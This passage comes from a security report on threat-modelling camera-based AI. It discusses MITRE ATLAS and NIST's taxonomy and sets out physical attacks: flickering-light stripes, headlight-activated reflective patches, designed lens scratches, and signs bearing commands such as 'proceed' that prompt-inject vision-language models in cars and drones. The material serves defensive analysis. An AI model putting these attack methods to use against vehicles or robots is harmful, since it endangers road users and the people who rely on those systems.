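A carmaker that accepts a risk because its model is secret needs to know if the model leaks, or if somebody invents an attack that works without access to it. It can look for new attacks in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), the MITRE catalogue that includes the Shanghai tax fraud and iProov's live face swap.

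### What the catalogue records

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A mitigation is a measure against one or more techniques. A case study describes an incident or a red-team exercise and lists the attacker's techniques in order.

MITRE took this structure from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, counts 14 tactics from ATT&CK and two specific to AI. These two are gaining access to the model and preparing the attack. Preparation includes training a substitute model, as MITRE's own team did before it printed its pattern.

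Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity rating. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one as having worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one as having been used by an attacker in a real incident. The rating describes the evidence for a technique, not its difficulty, so a technique that works every time can stay at "feasible" for years if nobody reports an attack.

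### Growth since 2020

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint project of MITRE, Microsoft and others. MITRE launched the current website in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). The figures for May 2026 come from MITRE's data file dated 27 May (MITRE, 2026) and from CyberDefenders' guide.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
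| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | About 70 | 57 |

MITRE added 20 cases in the first 51 months and 24 in the next eight. Much of the recent growth came from a project with 16 companies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, ten mitigations and 20 cases. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit entries, and produced a first rapid report on a new incident. MITRE now publishes a new version every month, so by October 2026 there are probably versions later than 2026.05, and anyone who quotes a total should say which version it comes from.

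Little of this growth concerns vision. All the techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 concern language models or agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks). Five of the 16 companies are banks and none is a carmaker, which may partly explain the emphasis.

MITRE's totals don't show how many cases involve vision. The *Case Studies Page*, an early list from the Threat Matrix project, has 11 cases, and four involve image or face recognition: MITRE's printed pattern, Clearview AI's exposed code, a Microsoft exercise with altered images, and a "camera hijack" that appears to be the tax fraud. iProov's exercise brings the count to at least five. Even if the true number were twice that, vision would account for less than a fifth of the 57 cases.

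Readers should also check the original entry before they use a case in a threat model. CyberDefenders describes the red team in the Microsoft stolen-model exercise as rebuilding the model by querying it repeatedly. In MITRE's version, the team found the files through a valid account. A designer who relied on CyberDefenders would limit the number of queries, which would not have protected the files.

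### How NIST's taxonomy differs

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, covers many of the same attacks as ATLAS but sorts them differently. It first separates attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, from attacks on generative ones. It then sorts each group by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE's printed pattern would be an evasion attack on a predictive system by an attacker without knowledge of the model. ATLAS breaks the same attack into steps, including the ordinary use of an account.

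The NIST taxonomy is therefore more useful for writing definitions and requirements, and ATLAS for planning a test. NIST publishes whole editions, such as those of January 2024 and March 2025, so its terms stay stable for longer than those in ATLAS, but new attacks take longer to appear. Neither is organised around the parts of a camera, so an analyst could work through both without considering attacks at the lens.

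### Light that only the camera sees as stripes

Several attacks since 2020 show what this can miss. One is GhostStripe, which exploits a sensor's rolling shutter. Suppose a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows, and a lamp shining on a road sign flashes 1,000 times a second. The camera then reads 50 rows during each 1-millisecond flash cycle. If each row's exposure is short, the picture contains about 20 bright bands and 20 dark ones, although a person looking at the sign sees steady light.

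Gupta and Passerone explain that the attacker makes the dark stripes with flashing light-emitting diodes. The stripes alone are not enough to mislead a sign recogniser, because they drift from frame to frame unless the flashing matches the camera's timing, and the sign grows in the picture as the car approaches. Guo and colleagues published the attack in 2024, using a system that adjusts the light to the camera and the car's movement. In tests with real equipment, the recogniser mislabelled the sign in up to 94% of frames as the car passed.

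That is the best result, and it was measured per frame rather than per approach. But the wrong label was stable, which matters if a car waits for several matching readings before it accepts a sign. The attack disproves the assumption that a person inspecting a sign sees what the camera sees. A sensor that exposes all its rows at once would not record the stripes, but such sensors usually cost more, and a carmaker can't install one with a software update.

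### Patches that wait for headlights

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, which is why road signs look bright to drivers at night. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues used it to make patches that look unremarkable by day and shine in the headlights of an approaching car. In *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025), they simulated the reflections and searched for effective patch positions without using the model's internals. They report success rates of at least 93.4% in driving tests at 35 metres and at least 60% against commercial sign-recognition systems.

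The second figure is more relevant to a carmaker, and it is surprisingly high given that ordinary stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations on the car-park roof. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tests used different cars, signs and lighting, but they show that a manufacturer can't use daytime tests to estimate the risk at night.

A road inspector checking signs by day could also miss the patches. The researchers suggest polarising filters as a defence, but these did not stop every attack. Inspecting signs at night from a vehicle with its headlights on would be simpler, since the inspector would then see roughly what the camera records.

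### A scratch that changes distances

Both of these attacks alter how a sign looks. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SLASH, which instead alters the camera by putting small scratches on its lens or protective cover. When a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through a scratch, some of it spreads into a streak across the picture. Software that estimates distance from a single image relies on outlines, shading and contrast, and a streak beside a car disturbs all three.

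The attacker chooses the angle and position of each scratch. The streak appears at the point on the scratch's projected line closest to the light, so it follows the headlights of an approaching car. Its length depends mostly on how far out of focus the scratch is:

$$c=A\,\frac{|z_f-z_s|}{z_s}.$$

Here $c$ is the length of the streak on the sensor, $A$ is the width of the lens opening, $z_f$ is the distance from the lens to the sensor, and $z_s$ is the distance at which a sharp image of the scratch would form. A scratch 13 millimetres in front of the researchers' lens gives a streak about 2 millimetres long. At 20 millimetres, the streak is 35% shorter, so the attacker has to know the gap between scratch and lens fairly well.

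He and colleagues first added simulated streaks to 892 frames from 33 recorded driving scenes. They optimised a pair of scratches for each sequence and tested three distance-estimation models. At night, the scratches made a vehicle appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Random scratches changed the average estimate by less than 8%, so ordinary wear is much less dangerous than a designed scratch. The designed scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect on scenes and vehicles not used to design them. Detectors that also identify the vehicle were harder to mislead, with average errors of at most 8.5%.

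For the physical test, the researchers mounted two cameras together, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover, and drove a white car towards them. In the strongest case, the car's estimated distance was 20 metres with the clean cover and about 26 metres with the scratched one. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers the six-metre difference in 0.43 seconds. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%, so a check in a dim garage would probably find nothing wrong.

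Adding a second camera does not necessarily prevent an attack. When He and colleagues scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera, it measured a surface 21 metres away as being about two metres away. Removing glare with software reduced the error but could also erase real parts of the scene. Training the model on attacked images stopped working once the researchers optimised new scratches against it.

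The attacker needs time alone with the camera, and the researchers did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars mount them. Their results therefore apply mainly to exposed cameras, such as those on some delivery robots and driverless taxis. Operators of these vehicles could shine a small lamp into each camera from several angles and look for streaks. This test would also find accidental damage, and a damaged cover is cheap to replace.

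### Signs that give orders

The last attack uses writing in a picture and needs no unusual optics. A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in words, so a developer can ask it what a robot or car should do next. If the picture contains writing, the model may treat that writing as part of its instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection when the text comes from a web page or a document.

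In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and their model CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, identified the apple as an iPod. The label changed only the name CLIP gave the object. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues went further in *CHAI* (2025) by placing signs with commands such as "proceed" in scenes, using a language model to find effective wording. They tested the signs on systems for driving, landing drones and tracking objects from the air, and on a small robotic car. In the driving tests, the signs succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases.

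The developers had assumed that the model would take instructions only from them. A rule to ignore all writing would make that true, but the car would then ignore stop signs too. A safer design lets the model send the rest of the car only sign types from a fixed list, which has no entry for a poster reading "proceed". An attacker could still make it report the wrong sign, and the car would lose some of the flexibility for which the developers chose the model.

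### Would a list from 2020 have included them?

The table compares two lists that an analyst could have written in October 2020. One contains every attack that researchers or victims had published by then. The other contains what could, in the analyst's judgement, go wrong at each stage of the path from scene to decision.

| Attack | On a list of known attacks? | On a list built from the stages? |
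|---|---|---|
| Flickering light (GhostStripe) | Probably not; a related attack appeared at a conference in 2021 | Yes, if the analyst knew that the sensor reads row by row |
| Reflective patch | Only as an ordinary sticker | Partly, if "lighting" included the car's own headlights |
| Scratch on the lens | Partly; researchers had put printed stickers on lenses in 2019 | Yes, at the lens |
| Written commands | No | No, because the model in the diagram could not follow instructions |

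The list built from the stages does better, but the comparison is biased in its favour in two ways. First, anyone who already knows about GhostStripe will easily see a warning in the words "rolling shutter". Second, an entry written in 2020 might have said only "unusual light disturbs the sensor", and a tester who followed it might have tried a bright torch and found nothing.

The choice of attacks also matters. All four surprised people, and a table of attacks that criminals used to make money would look different. MITRE's early page already described how a virtual camera defeats a face check, and iProov's team used a virtual camera again in 2024. A bank that had worked through the known attacks in 2021 would have prepared for the virtual camera, the attack it was most likely to face.

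Known attacks are also easier to rank, because somebody has recorded what the attacker needed. A list built from the stages lacks that evidence and grows quickly. Applying the six STRIDE threats to each of nine stages gives 54 entries, most of which would describe attacks that nobody has carried out. A team that spent two weeks on each entry would need about two years.

The two lists are most useful together. An analyst can draw the path first, then match each known attack to a stage. Stages with several known attacks need the usual tests. A stage with none may be safe, or researchers may not have looked at it, so it deserves a short exploratory test. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, keeps a copy of ATLAS in which the entry for physical countermeasures lists laser pointers and light bulbs as tools for disrupting sensors. An analyst could have used that entry to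 place GhostStripe at the sensor, but it doesn't include how fast a tester should flash the lamp.

### When to review a threat model

Written commands became a threat because developers switched to a different kind of model. Li and colleagues summarise this as "deeper capability entails broader risk". In their scheme, an attacker can deceive a face-recognition lock only through what it senses. An attacker can also use language to deceive a museum robot that holds conversations, and a robot that remembers past conversations can carry a false memory into later ones.

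Threat models also become outdated when the system stays the same, because tools get cheaper and published code makes attacks easier to repeat. A defence can create new weaknesses too, as switching off the colour cameras did in Windows Hello.

The events in the table should each trigger a review, starting with the entries in the last column.

| Event | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New sensor or optics | A carmaker adds an infrared camera | Attacks with light, and the rule that combines the sensors |
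| New kind of model | A vision-language model replaces a classifier | The diagram of the whole path |
| New use | A sign reader that informed the driver starts to brake | Impact ratings |
| Cheaper attack | Somebody publishes code or sells a kit | Time, expertise and equipment |
| New defence | The camera starts to sign its frames | Variants aimed at the defence, and ways of switching it off |
| Unexplained error | The same junction causes several misreadings | The assumption that errors there are accidental |

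Someone has to be responsible for noticing these events. Following ATLAS takes little time, since at three new cases a month, with perhaps one in ten about vision, a reviewer would have about four relevant cases a year to read. ATLAS isn't enough on its own, because attacks like GhostStripe and SLASH appear first at research conferences. A yearly review on a fixed date is also sensible, since several small changes can add up to a different system even if none of them seems important.

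### Incidents that nobody reports

A catalogue of incidents also depends on victims noticing and being willing to report them. MITRE complains on its early page that machine-learning systems in use have "little to no logging and alerting".

The four attacks leave different evidence. GhostStripe leaves nothing on the road after the attacker turns off the lamp, but the stripes are visible in the recorded frames. A scratch stays on the lens and looks like wear. Reflective patches and written signs stay in place until somebody removes them. A car that saved a few seconds of raw video whenever its map and camera disagreed about a sign would preserve much of this evidence, but the video would take up storage and reduce privacy.

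Victims who notice an attack may not report it. A bank may fear losing customers or attracting imitators, and a supplier's contract may forbid it to discuss the product. Police may ask for silence during an investigation. To make reporting easier, MITRE has been developing protected and anonymous channels. But anonymity can leave other users uninformed, as happened to owners of the car model C2.

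A maturity rating below "realized" doesn't show that nobody has used a technique, especially with attacks like SLASH, where the victim may see only a worn lens and replace it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require protection against these attacks in systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lives. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses.

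The article lists inputs designed to make a model err, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Where appropriate, a provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve such attacks, and to control their effects. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no test. It is debatable whether a scratch on a lens counts as an "input", but the general duty to resist outsiders should cover it.

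The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as identifying people at a distance or safety functions in road traffic. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

Several of the systems in the earlier cases fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a bank's identity check or a laptop's face sign-in. Cars come under their own type-approval rules, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new ones. A junction system that warns cars about pedestrians could well count as a safety function in road traffic. Its supplier would then have until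 December 2027 to show how the system copes with altered video.
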